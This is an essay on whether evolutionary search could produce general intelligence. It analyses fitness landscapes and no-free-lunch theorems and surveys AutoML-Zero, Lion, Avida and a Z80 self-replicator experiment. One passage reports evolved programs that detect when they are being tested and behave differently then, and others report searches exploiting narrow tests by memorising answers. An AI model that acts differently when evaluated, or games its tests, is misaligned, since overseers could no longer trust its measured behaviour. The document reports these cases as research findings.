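Nobody has measured how rare capable programs are in any language. Even on the cluster with the fastest tests, blind luck would have a real chance only if their rarity were about 45 bits or less. At 55 bits the cluster's chance of success would be about one in a thousand, and at 65 bits about one in a million.

Most of the jobs in the experiments fall within the range of the fastest tests. Sorting had a rarity of 10 to 25 bits, self-copying 16 to 28, and the Towers of Hanoi 33 to 44. We can't infer from this that intelligence is probably in the same range, because blind search can measure the rarity only of things it finds. A search for a job with a rarity of 100 bits would look like the search for self-copying in SUBLEQ, which had no successes and gave no indication of how far away the nearest one was.

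Forty-five bits is less than six bytes. Karpathy's file is more than 350 times as long, even at the compressed estimate of 16,000 bits, and it trains a model that can only invent names. A much shorter capable program may exist, and capable programs would be less rare if there were many different ones. But these factors would have to reduce the rarity by thousands of bits, and the programs would have to show their ability in a test lasting a fraction of a second. Premise 2 is therefore unproven but very likely true for random code in an ordinary programming language. A language with ready-made instructions for building and training neural networks could make capable programs far less rare, but each candidate would still need training before a test could reveal what it had learned.

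## What selection adds to blind search

Premise 3 is that a short run of selection cannot make up for the rarity of capable programs. How much selection helps depends on the fitness function. One fitness function can cut the search for a target to a few seconds, while another leaves the search for the same target no better than guessing. This is easier to see with strings of bits than with programs, because mathematicians can calculate how long the search takes.

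### The same string under different fitness functions

Suppose a run has to find one particular string of 1,000 zeros and ones. There are 2^1000 strings of that length, or about 10^301, so the target has a rarity of 1,000 bits.

The simplest algorithm for this task keeps a single parent. It starts with a random string of n bits, copies it, and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, so one bit changes on average. If the copy scores at least as well as the parent, it replaces the parent. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) studies this algorithm because findings about it often hold for more complicated ones.

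Let the score be the number of correct bits, a problem that theorists call OneMax. If s bits are still wrong, a child is better than its parent whenever one of those s bits flips and nothing else does. As *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) shows, the chance of this is at least s/(en), where e is about 2.718. With 500 bits wrong, an improvement takes five or six tries at most, and the last wrong bit takes about 2,700. Adding up the waiting times for every value of s gives roughly

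e × n × ln n ≈ 19,000 evaluations

A more exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) lowers this to about 16,900. A single core running 10,000 tests a second would need less than two seconds.

If the correct string instead scores one and every other string scores zero, the problem is what theorists call a needle in a haystack. With no partial credit, the algorithm needs on the order of 2^1000 evaluations, like a blind search. The target has a rarity of 1,000 bits under both fitness functions. Rarity alone therefore determines how many evaluations a blind search needs, but not how many a search with selection needs.

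Between these extremes are jump functions. The score rises with the number of correct bits until only k are wrong, drops sharply if fewer than k are wrong, and reaches its maximum when all are right. A parent with k wrong bits can improve only by flipping exactly those k at once, which takes about e × n^k evaluations. Doerr and colleagues show that flipping each bit with probability k/n instead of 1/n cuts this to about (en/k)^k, the best that any fixed rate can do. For n = 1,000, the formulas give these figures:

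| Bits that must flip at once | Evaluations at rate 1/n | Evaluations at the best rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 × 10^6 | 1.8 × 10^6 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^9 | 7.4 × 10^8 |
| 4 | 2.7 × 10^12 | 2.1 × 10^11 |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10^15 | 4.7 × 10^13 |
| 6 | 2.7 × 10^18 | 8.6 × 10^15 |

The cluster can run 4 × 10^13 evaluations in five days. All its cores can work on one jump, because they can test different children of the same parent. At the usual rate, it would cross a gap of four bits in under eight hours and a gap of five in about ten months. At the best rate, it would have a better than even chance of crossing a gap of five within the five days, but it would be very unlikely to cross a gap of six.

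An operator who doesn't know k can't choose the best rate in advance, so Doerr and colleagues suggest drawing a new rate at random for each child, usually low but occasionally high. This is nearly as fast as using the best rate for every k. In their experiments with gaps of eight bits, it was at least 2,000 times faster than the usual rate.

Crossover can also help. Suppose two parents each have five wrong bits, in different places. A child that takes each bit from either parent with equal chance gets all ten right once in 1,024 tries, on average. But selection tends to fill a population with near copies, which makes it hard to keep the parents different. For a genetic algorithm with ordinary settings, the best result that Doerr and colleagues cite is about n^(k−1) × log n evaluations, a reduction a little less than having one fewer wrong bit would give. Some algorithms do much better, but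 according to *Lazy Parameter Tuning and Control* (2021) they may be fitted too closely to this one test problem. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports that larger populations without crossover still need about n^k evaluations.

At the usual mutation rate, each extra bit in a gap multiplies the number of evaluations needed to cross it by 1,000. Separate gaps only add to the total, because selection keeps what the run has already gained. Crossing ten four-bit gaps one after another would take about 2.7 × 10^13 evaluations, which the cluster could complete in its five days. Crossing a single 40-bit gap would take more than 10^120 evaluations.

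Similar arithmetic applies to programs. In a program of 100 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, a mutation that replaces each instruction with probability 1/100 makes any particular replacement once in 900 tries. An improvement that needs four particular replacements at once takes about 1.8 × 10^12 evaluations, and one that needs five takes 1.6 × 10^15. The cluster can therefore find improvements that need up to four simultaneous replacements with fast tests, or up to three with one-second tests.

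### Hills, traps and level ground

A fitness landscape shows these differences as a map. Each candidate is a place on the map, its neighbours are the candidates one small change away, and its height is its score. OneMax is a single hill where some step leads upwards from every place except the top. A jump function has the same hill, but with a ring of low ground around the summit. Every place just outside the ring is a local optimum, meaning that all small changes lead downwards although higher ground exists elsewhere.

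Stepping stones are the intermediate candidates that let a genetic algorithm reach a distant solution. Each one has to score better than the last and be close enough to it for mutation or crossover to produce. A candidate that would be useful later but doesn't improve the score now isn't a stepping stone, because selection doesn't favor it.

On some landscapes, called deceptive, selection leads the search away from the target and makes it much worse than blind guessing. Suppose the score counts wrong bits instead of correct ones, except that the fully correct string scores highest of all. The one-parent algorithm quickly climbs to the string in which all 1,000 bits are wrong, and then has to flip every one of them at once. At the usual mutation rate, this takes about 1,000^1000, or 10^3000, evaluations, while blind guessing needs only about 10^301.

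A neutral network is a set of candidates with equal scores, linked by small changes, so a search can drift across it without lowering its score. Drifting helps because candidates that behave identically can have different neighbours. On the toy machine, "MUL x, ADD 1, SUB 1" and "ADD 1, SUB 1, MUL x" both compute x². Replacing the last instruction of the first program with ADD x gives the target, x² + x + 1, but no single replacement in the second program does. In a longer program, unused code can change freely until a further mutation brings it into use. In *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (Cepelewicz, 2018), the computer scientist Lee Spector warns that rewarding short programs can strip out apparent junk that later generations might have needed, leaving the search stuck.

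Selection can still be slow to climb a landscape without moats or traps. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) describes landscapes where a route upwards exists, but reaching even the nearest local optimum takes an infeasible number of steps. Such landscapes can arise when the effect of one change depends on which others have already happened.

### Why small changes usually break ordinary code

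The toy machine has an unusually smooth fitness landscape. All nine programs that differ from "MUL x, ADD x, ADD 1" by one instruction are wrong, but three of them have a total error of only 4. Every list of instructions runs, no program loops, and most instructions change the number in the register only slightly.

In ordinary code, by contrast, deleting one bracket can stop a working program from running. Genetic programming can avoid that problem by using a language in which every candidate is valid, but valid changes can be just as destructive. If a sorting program swaps two numbers when the first is larger, changing "larger" to "smaller" makes it sort the list backwards. A loop that counts down to zero may never stop if it is changed to count up. Later instructions work on the results of earlier ones, so one error can spoil everything that follows.

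Building such code in small steps is hard for the same reason. A loop needs a start, an end and a condition that eventually stops it. A program with only two of these may score no better than a program with none, and in that case mutation has to supply all three together. A ready-made loop instruction supplies them in one step, which also explains why sorting programs were so common in Stimpson's easiest language.

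The choice of mutations matters too. Spector's team let mutations add and delete instructions throughout a program instead of always replacing one with another. According to Cepelewicz, this greatly increased the number of paths through program space and led to better solutions.

Neural networks have a smoother fitness landscape than programs do, because a slight change to one weight usually changes the output only slightly. A search over weights can therefore find small improvements where a search over instructions would find mostly broken programs. This removes one common obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee a clear route to general intelligence.

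### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

A well-known theorem appears to show that no search method can be better than guessing. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. Let F be the set of all functions that assign one of these scores to each candidate. An algorithm tests m different candidates, choosing each in the light of the scores so far, and d is the list of scores it sees, in order. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any m and any list d,

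Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every function f in F. If all fitness functions are equally likely, every algorithm therefore has the same chance of seeing any given list of scores. Any measure of performance based on those scores has the same average for all algorithms, including blind search.

A small example shows why. There are four two-bit strings, and if each can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible fitness functions. Suppose an algorithm has tested one string and it scored 1. Eight functions fit that result, and whichever untested string the algorithm tries next, four of them give it a 1 and four give it a 0. The first score doesn't help predict the second, so averaged over these functions, no way of choosing the next string is better than any other.

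The theorem is correct, but it averages over an enormous number of functions that nobody would ever use. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, informally sorts fitness functions into three kinds. Nice functions give a search useful hints, deceptive ones give misleading hints, and random ones have no structure. Random functions are by far the most numerous, and an algorithm can do no better than guess on them.

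Under a later version of the theorem, all algorithms tie on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, as Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. This means that if you take any function in the set and reassign its scores among the candidates, the result is also in the set. A set containing OneMax on 1,000 bits would have to include every shuffling of its 2^1000 scores. Almost none of these shuffled functions has a description much shorter than a full table of scores, which no computer could store. The fitness functions that people use have to fit into a program and run in a reasonable time. McDermott cites proofs that the condition is not met by common problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, which is closely related to scheduling lorries.

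There is also a no-free-lunch theorem for learning from data, but neural networks still learn from real data. The theorems therefore don't show that evolution can't work on real problems, because the same argument would rule out today's AI. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive* (2023) finds that real datasets are highly compressible, unlike almost all the data that the learning theorem averages over, and that neural networks favour simple patterns.

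The No Free Lunch theorems don't show that evolution does work, either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies that the theorem is a reason to treat all problems as equally likely, but adds that knowing they aren't equally likely is not enough to choose an algorithm. Performance depends on how well the algorithm matches the problems it is used on. In one experiment that Cepelewicz describes, the computer scientist Hector Zenil and colleagues evolved grids of zeros and ones towards set targets, and reached them significantly faster when mutations favoured grids with short descriptions. The same bias would hinder the search if the targets had no pattern. Anyone who expects a genetic algorithm to find general intelligence still has to argue that the fitness landscape suits it.

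### Is there a speed limit?

Even on a smooth hill, selection might be able to add only so much information per generation, as Yudkowsky argued in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has kept one possibility in eight, which is three bits of information. Yudkowsky put the figure for mammals at about one bit per generation, shared among all the genes in the population. He then tried to calculate how much information selection can protect against copying errors. These affect about one DNA letter in 10^8 per generation, and each harmful error eventually takes a death to remove, so he put the limit at about 10^8 letters, or 25 megabytes.

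An addendum to the post withdraws that calculation, which Yudkowsky's own simulation did not support. The discussion site LessWrong has a summary of the debate that identifies the error. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so some offspring carry more than their share of harmful mutations, and the death of one of them removes several at once.

The same shuffling, which biologists call recombination, can also speed up improvement. David MacKay showed this in 1999 with a model that *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) describes and rejects. Each genome is a string of G bits, and its fitness is the number of good ones, so the problem is OneMax again, with a population. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to roughly one bit per generation with mutation alone, but a number of bits proportional to the square root of G with recombination.

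In a population of 1,000 random strings of 1,000 bits, each string has 500 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The better half averages about 13 more good bits than the whole population. If these survivors recombine, their children keep nearly all of that gain, and recombination restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can add another ten or so. The gains shrink as fewer bad bits remain, but the population is almost perfect after about 80 generations.

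Without recombination, repeatedly keeping the better half soon fills the population with copies of its best string, which has about 550 good bits at the start. After that, every improvement has to come from a new mutation. At one bit per generation, the remaining 450 bits take about 450 generations. The square root comes from the spread in the number of good bits. For a genome of 100 million bits, the standard deviation is 5,000, so the better half is thousands of bits ahead of the average.

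Recombination reduces the number of generations, but the computation a run needs depends on the number of evaluations. If each generation tests 2,000 children, the population with recombination uses about 160,000 evaluations and the one without it uses about 900,000. The one-parent algorithm needs only 16,900, also without recombination. A large population is worth the extra evaluations only if its members can be tested at the same time or if the landscape has gaps that a single parent can't cross.

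Worden's main objection is that good bits don't simply add up in living things. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, and an eye or a brain works only if many parts fit together. Worden imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design information and raises fitness by 20%. About one animal in 10^12 would have all 40 bits by chance, so the organ has to evolve in stages, for instance ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so all ten take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden says this argument isn't rigorous.

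The objection to simple addition is reasonable, and it applies to code at least as much as to eyes. But most of the delay in the example comes from the small advantage of 2%. A genetic algorithm can ignore the size of an advantage and breed only from the best sixteenth of each generation, so each stage would spread almost immediately. The assumption that there are ten stages matters more, because without them the organ would not evolve at all. Hledik (2022) proves a general limit on how fast selection can accumulate information, and finds that the process is most efficient when selection on each part of the genome is weak, as it is in a landscape with many small rewards, such as OneMax.

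Even one bit per generation would be fast for a computer. With fast tests and 2,000 children per generation, the laptop completes about 1.7 million generations in a night. That would yield 1.7 million bits, compared with the 32 bits that blind search can reach. With one-minute tests, the cluster would complete 36,000 generations in five days, and 36,000 bits is more than twice the compressed estimate for Karpathy's program. A speed limit of this kind would therefore not stop a short run. But a run can reach that limit only if its fitness function rewards something useful in every generation.

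### What a route to general intelligence would need

Premise 3 is false as a general statement about genetic algorithms. If each correct bit of a 16,000-bit learning program raised fitness equally, as in OneMax, the one-parent algorithm would find the program after about 390,000 evaluations, whereas blind search would need about 2^16,000.

But a fitness function can count a program's correct bits only if it already contains that program, and OneMax is easy because it contains the answer in this way. When the program is unknown, the fitness function has to score candidates by what they do. The premise then depends on whether a series of programs leads from the starting population to a capable one, with each program behaving measurably better than the last and only a few changes away from it. For random code and fast tests on the cluster, "a few" means about four particular instructions.

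A single wider gap would stop the run if every route had to cross it. But there may be many routes, and many ways across each gap. If a thousand different sets of five changes would each bring the same improvement, the expected number of evaluations falls from 1.6 × 10^15 to 1.6 × 10^12, which the cluster could complete. We can't determine from theory how many such routes lead to general intelligence, or whether any do.

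## What programs evolved from scratch have achieved

Experiments can't settle that question either, but they show how far evolved programs have got. The most useful experiments start from scratch, with empty programs or random code, because when a search starts with good code, its success may be due to the person who wrote that code.

### Learning algorithms built from school mathematics

In AutoML-Zero, the 2020 search that supplied the testing speeds used earlier, Real and colleagues at Google tried to evolve programs that learn from examples. They gave the search 65 operations that pupils typically learn by the end of secondary school, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a vector by a matrix. They left out derivatives, which gradient descent relies on, so the search would have to build any such calculation from simpler steps.

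Each candidate has three parts. Setup runs once and can put starting values into memory. Predict takes an example, such as a picture, and outputs a number as its guess. Learn then receives the right answer and can change the memory. To score a candidate, the system alternates Predict and Learn over a set of training examples, then runs Predict alone on new examples and measures the error. The researchers designed this frame, so the cycle of guessing, checking and adjusting didn't have to evolve.

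The search repeatedly picks a few programs at random, copies the best one with a mutation, and discards the oldest program in the population. A mutation can add or remove an instruction, change one of an instruction's inputs or outputs, or replace all the instructions in one part of the program.

The team first measured how rare good programs were on very easy tasks. One was linear regression, where the right answer is a weighted sum of eight input numbers. They allowed only the operations that a known solution uses, and fixed each part of the program at that solution's length. Even so, only one random program in 10^7 beat a standard hand-written method, a rarity of 23 bits. On other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12, or 40 bits. Good programs would probably be even rarer in the full language.

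Evolution found good programs for linear regression five times as often as random search did, an advantage of a little over two bits. Each run counted as at most one success, so the true advantage may be larger. The gap widened greatly as the tasks became harder. This fits the theory, because harder tasks leave more room for partial successes that selection can build on.

In the next experiment, evolution had to find a program that could predict the output of small two-layer neural networks with random weights. The team again helped by allowing only the operations that such a network needs, three each for Setup and Predict and eight for Learn. Random search found no solution. Evolution found different solutions depending on the number of tasks in the test. With a single task, all the data came from the same network, and evolution copied that network's weights into the program as constants,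 so the program gave the right answers without learning anything.

No single set of constants could fit all 100 tasks, because each was based on a different network. Evolution then produced a program that starts with random weights and adjusts them using backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight contributed to an error. The program has 14 instructions after useless ones are removed, and one of its steps only approximates the textbook method.

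A run is therefore likely to produce a learner only if its tests vary enough that memorised answers fail. If the haulage company's run scored every candidate on the same week of deliveries, a program with a good timetable written into it would do as well as one that could work out a timetable for any week.

### What five days on 10,000 cores produced

Real and colleagues then removed much of the help. Predict and Learn could now use 58 operations each, their lengths could vary, and every program started empty. The programs had to tell two kinds of object apart in small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. To make testing fast, the team reduced each photograph from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The search used 10,000 processor cores for five days, the same budget as the cluster in the earlier calculations.

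In 13 of 20 such searches, the best program did better than a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of objects the search had not used. The team then tuned the constants of the best program overall and tested it on full-size photographs and three other collections. A random guess would be right half the time.

| Images | Linear method | Hand-designed two-layer network | Best evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
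| CIFAR-10 | 77.65% | 82.22% | 84.06% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.58% | 85.14% | 88.12% |
| ImageNet, at reduced size | 76.44% | 78.44% | 80.78% |
| Fashion MNIST | 97.90% | 98.21% | 98.60% |

The comparison was fair because tuning the hand-designed methods used as much computing as finding and tuning the evolved program. The evolved program contained several techniques that researchers already knew. The most valuable was making predictions with the sum of the weights from every training step instead of the latest weights. Removing it lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

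The experiment needed more than a plain evolutionary algorithm. In a smaller version with 1,000 cores, the plain algorithm failed to beat a simple neural network in any of 30 runs. The team then let the cores exchange programs, stopped retesting duplicates, added a second set of images and stopped testing weak candidates early. With all four changes, about half the runs beat the network.

People also had to repair some of the evolved programs. Every learner needs a suitable learning rate, which sets how large its adjustments are. Some programs used another quantity as their learning rate because it happened to have a good value on the small training tasks. On larger images that quantity changed, and accuracy could drop dramatically until a researcher read the code and replaced that quantity with a constant.

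The language also limited what could evolve. It had no loops or functions, so evolution would have had to discover each additional layer of a network separately. The best image classifiers of the time relied on convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image, but the language could not express it.

This is probably the closest published match to the cluster run imagined earlier, except that its designers wanted a program that learns and gave the search a structure for learning. Starting with only school mathematics, the search produced a program that sorts pictures into two groups slightly better than a simple neural network does. That is a real achievement, but the result is very far from a program that can learn and solve problems across many fields.

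### Later searches began with human code

In their last experiments, Real and colleagues filled the starting population with the evolved two-layer network and varied the training time and the number of training examples. With little training time, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrank as training went on, compared with 3 of 30 with more time. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a step that added random noise, compared with none of 30 with 800 examples. Adding noise is a known way to stop a network from memorising its examples. Evolution was good at adapting a working program to new conditions, and later projects made more use of this.

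Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, evolved only the optimiser, the part of a learning system that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. People supplied the network, the data and the code that calculates the gradients. The starting population consisted of copies of AdamW, the optimiser most developers were already using.

Random code would have been a poor place to start. The team tested more than two million random programs, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW, so programs as good as AdamW probably have a rarity of more than 20 bits in this language. Each test trained a small neural network, which took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. A run on 100 chips lasted about three days and tested only 20,000 to 30,000 programs, after skipping about 90% of candidates as duplicates. With that many tests, blind search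 could be expected to find programs with a rarity of up to about 15 bits. The whole project took about 3,000 chip-days.

The result was Lion, an optimiser that is simpler than AdamW. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, while Lion keeps one and uses only its sign, so every weight moves by the same amount at each step. Lion cut the computation needed to train some image models by up to a factor of five, and Google used it in its search advertising. On some large language tasks, though, it was not measurably better than AdamW.

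Like AutoML-Zero, the search had trouble with narrow tests. Scores on the small networks kept rising after the programs had begun to get worse at training networks about 500 times larger, and in half of 50 runs this happened early. The team had to select the programs that still worked at full size and then simplify them. Preliminary experiments also allowed loops, conditions and new functions, but these did not lead to better programs.

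Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Guided Evolution with Binary Discriminators for ML Program Search*, made the optimiser search 3.7 times faster, again starting from AdamW. They trained a neural network to predict whether a mutated program would beat its parent, and the search skipped most mutations that looked unpromising. They also tested the method on puzzles in which evolution starts from random formulas and has to recover a hidden one. On one puzzle, ordinary evolution failed to find the formula in 100,000 evaluations, while the guided version found it in 20,000.

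Lion is the most useful program in this section and the one that relies most on the work of human programmers. A search that starts from expert code is good evidence that evolution can improve such code, but it can't show that evolution could have written it from scratch. The same is true of searches in which a language model writes the variations.

### Rewards for simpler abilities

The theory of stepping stones predicts that a complex ability will evolve much more easily if simpler abilities also earn rewards. In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, using Avida, the system of self-copying programs described earlier. They began with a handwritten program that could copy itself but couldn't do any logic. Programs that could compute any of nine logical functions earned extra processor time, which let them copy themselves faster. The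 hardest function was EQU, which shows where two strings of bits agree. Avida's language had only one logical instruction, NAND, so a program had to combine several NANDs to compute EQU.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. The simpler functions helped mainly because selection could preserve them as steps toward EQU. None of them was essential, so there must have been several routes to EQU.

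Operators can also reward things without meaning to. In *Digital Evolution*, a feature article about Avida, Adami recalls that the team would leave an early version running overnight and find "weird things" in the morning, because a programming error had sent evolution in a strange direction. Surprises like this need only a mistake in the rules, and they are much more common than surprising abilities.

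### Arithmetic from random bytes

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, which Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues published in July 2026, describes a more recent experiment that began with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each, rather than a handwritten ancestor. The bytes are machine code for the Z80, a 1970s processor with no multiply instruction. The team divided the programs among 32 niches and gave each niche its own formula to compute, such as 2n, n² + n or n³.

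In each round, mutation replaces one byte in about one program in 64. The system then tests programs on three whole numbers between 0 and 15. A program that gets all three right has at least a 70% chance of running together with a partner, and a higher chance if it finished quickly. A program that fails has a 30% chance. As in BFF, a program spreads only if its own code writes a copy over its partner. Partners are usually neighbours in the same niche, but 5% of the time the system picks one from the whole population.

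The earliest replicators to take over needed all 32 bytes for copying, leaving no room for arithmetic, so the number of niches with a solution fell. Later replicators copied themselves using only a few bytes and used some of the rest for calculation. The table shows how often a run found each formula within a million rounds. It also includes a version in which the system copied the programs, so they could use all their bytes for the task.

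| Type of formula | Number of formulas | Runs that solved each one | The same, with copying built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, such as 2n | 18 | a large majority | a large majority |
| Quadratic, such as n² + n | 10 | about 50–60% | over 96% on average |
| Cubic, such as n³ | 4 | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

(A formula counted as solved when a tenth of the programs in its niche were right for all 16 inputs. Only the remainder after division by 256 had to be correct.)

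These are small problems. A run tests at most about 3 × 10^11 programs, and a blind search of that many could find programs with a rarity of up to about 38 bits. With copying built in, one evolved program for n + 1 uses three bytes, so programs for that formula have a rarity of at most 24 bits and a blind search would find one easily. The program for n² + n uses eight bytes and a loop, so the rarity for that formula could be as high as 64 bits. Selection may therefore have been essential for the quadratic and cubic formulas, although nobody has measured how rare their solutions are.

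The exchange between niches mattered more than the number of programs working on a formula. When Cicala and colleagues set the whole population to work on one formula at a time, each formula had 32 times as many programs as before, but these populations solved at most 15 of the 32 formulas, all among the simplest. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Niches without exchange solved only linear formulas. Drawing half of all partners from the whole population also reduced the number of harder formulas solved.

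In the linked niches, a program that had solved an easy formula could spread to a niche with a harder one and evolve further there. The team compared two fixed sequences of tasks, one that began with n, n², n³ and one that followed a route common in successful runs (2n, n² + n, 2n² + n, n³ + n² + n). The second did markedly better on quadratic and cubic formulas, though someone designing the steps in advance might well have chosen the first. Partial credit may have failed for a similar reason, since a program whose answers are numerically close to n³ doesn't necessarily contain code useful for computing n³.

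Some programs also evolved to behave differently when they were being tested. During a test, one of the processor's registers held the input, which was usually above zero. When a program ran with a partner, the same register always started at zero. In a minority of runs, programs used this difference to stop early in tests but carry on and copy themselves when they had a partner. This behaviour took only a few instructions and arose by accident. The researchers had not planned it, but they had rewarded it by giving faster programs a better chance of finding a partner.

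The 32-byte limit was less restrictive than it looks. In a larger experiment with 64 niches, a program evolved that computes n⁶ + n² + n and copies itself. It builds up the answer by repeated multiplication, using a nested form of the calculation known as Horner's method. Still, every task in the study was a polynomial with one input, and the system rewarded each one explicitly.

### Yampolskiy's verdict and the reason for it

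In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the field's achievements and concluded that nobody had yet evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. A program counts as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" rules out starting from an earlier version of the program but allows existing code libraries.

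The review cites a 2017 system called AI Programmer, which took 5,700 generations to write a program that prints "hi" and more than six million for one that prints "I love all humans". An earlier review by other researchers had found no evolved program with loops nested more than two deep. Genetic programming had produced better results in engineering, including two patentable inventions from a 28.8-day run on a 1,000-node machine, but Yampolskiy regards all such successes as the optimisation of designs, not as new software. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, a study of Avida's language, gives a milder version of the same assessment. It reports that evolutionary algorithms rival human designers at tasks from steering finless rockets to repairing software bugs, but that the complexity of their solutions tends to be limited.

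Yampolskiy considers several explanations, including incompetent programmers and a mistake in Darwin's theory, and settles on a lack of computing power. His main evidence is Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's estimate of the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence. They estimate that all living animals have about 10^25 neurons in total. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in a one-year run would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second, depending mostly on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The fastest supercomputer of 2018 had a peak of about 10^17 FLOP per second, so even the lowest estimate was about 80 trillion times that. In a second estimate, Matt Mahoney counts operations on DNA, RNA and proteins instead of neurons and arrives at about 10^50 operations in total.

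These numbers may explain why nobody has evolved a human-level mind on a computer, but they don't explain why nobody had evolved a program that a programmer could write in an hour. Evolving such a program might take far less computation than the billion years of animal evolution that produced programmers. To show otherwise, one would have to know how quickly the computation needed to evolve a program rises with the program's complexity, which the estimates don't cover.

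The fitness function is at least as likely as a lack of computing power to have limited these programs. In both Avida and the Z80 experiment, researchers turned almost certain failure into frequent success by changing only what the system rewarded or how the tasks were connected, while keeping the computing budget roughly the same. If a test gives no credit for the steps that lead to a program, a larger computer mostly makes more unguided guesses.

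Yampolskiy considers poor fitness functions as part of a broader objection that simulated environments may be too simple. Yampolskiy replies that the internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life are already more complex than the early Earth. This doesn't address the problem of poor fitness functions, because even in a complex environment, a program that is halfway to being useful can score the same as one that does nothing.

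Elsewhere the review nearly concedes the point, calling the scoring of software "particularly ill defined" and asking how anyone could score an operating system without human users. Using people as judges would make each test very slow. Someone also has to design the better scoring, and for a large program, devising a series of tests that rewards every useful step might take as much work as writing the program.

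One reader raises a different objection in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, a discussion of the article on the forum Peaceful Science. The reader suggests that code is a poor analogy for DNA and that genetic algorithms do better with neural networks. This agrees with what we know about fitness landscapes, since small changes usually break code but rarely break a network. A poor record at evolving ordinary code therefore doesn't show that a search over a network's weights would do equally badly.

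Yampolskiy also points to the history of artificial neural networks, which is a reason to be careful about dismissing a method. Researchers began working on them in 1943, and until about 2010 it was reasonable to ask why they performed so much worse than brains. Then they improved enormously, largely because of more data and faster computers. Evolved software might improve in a similar way, although the experiments with stepping stones suggest that faster computers would not be enough.

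### Whether the verdict still holds

The review's comparison of the field's progress with random search has not held up. AutoML-Zero beat random search by a wider margin on harder tasks, and the Lion search beat a random search that had four times as much computing.

Whether anyone has now evolved a non-trivial program depends on how strictly one reads the conditions. An average programmer who knew only school mathematics might well need more than an hour to invent the learning algorithm that AutoML-Zero found for CIFAR-10. The same is true of an evolved 32-byte Z80 program that computes n⁶ + n² + n and copies itself. But people designed the framework and the tasks in both cases, and in AutoML-Zero they also tuned the result. Neither program comes close to showing that evolution can replace a working programmer, which is the standard Yampolskiy had in mind.

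The programs evolved so far are much smaller than even a small language model. The Z80 program is 256 bits long, and the best CIFAR-10 program has fewer than 20 instructions once the redundant ones are removed, or a few hundred bits. Both are well beyond the 45 bits that a blind search on the cluster could reach, so selection can achieve far more than blind search when the tests suit it. But Karpathy's small language model, at the compressed estimate of 16,000 bits, is about 50 times as long as these programs, and nobody has found a series of tests that would lead evolution from random code to a program like that.

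## What the evolution of human intelligence implies about the computation needed

Biological evolution is the only known case in which variation and selection have produced general intelligence from simple beginnings, and nobody designed its tests. Premise 4 is that this took far more computation than a short run could match. Checking this requires converting hundreds of millions of years of animal life into arithmetic operations, and the published conversions differ by a factor of more than 10^20.

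### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

The best-known conversion, the one that Yampolskiy cites, comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They were examining an argument that people can build human-level AI because blind evolution managed to produce human intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had both argued along these lines. One version, the "argument from evolutionary algorithms", has three premises:

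- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not hard for an evolutionary process.
- Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to repeat, within a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our past.

If all three are true, genetic algorithms will before long produce systems with human-level intelligence.

"Not hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so most planets with life also develop intelligence. In the hard case, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops intelligence.

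The argument is about a deliberate project with a very large computer, not an accident, but the computing power it needs is the same quantity described as enormous in premise 4. If no computer can come close to repeating evolution, a short run can't succeed that way either. It could still succeed by a method that needs less computation, so a high estimate for repeating evolution makes an accident less likely without ruling it out.

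### Counting neurons

Testing the candidates usually takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm, and testing a candidate's intelligence requires running its brain. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons rather than animals. They left out evolution before the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago, because computers run on electricity and a programmer doesn't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells.

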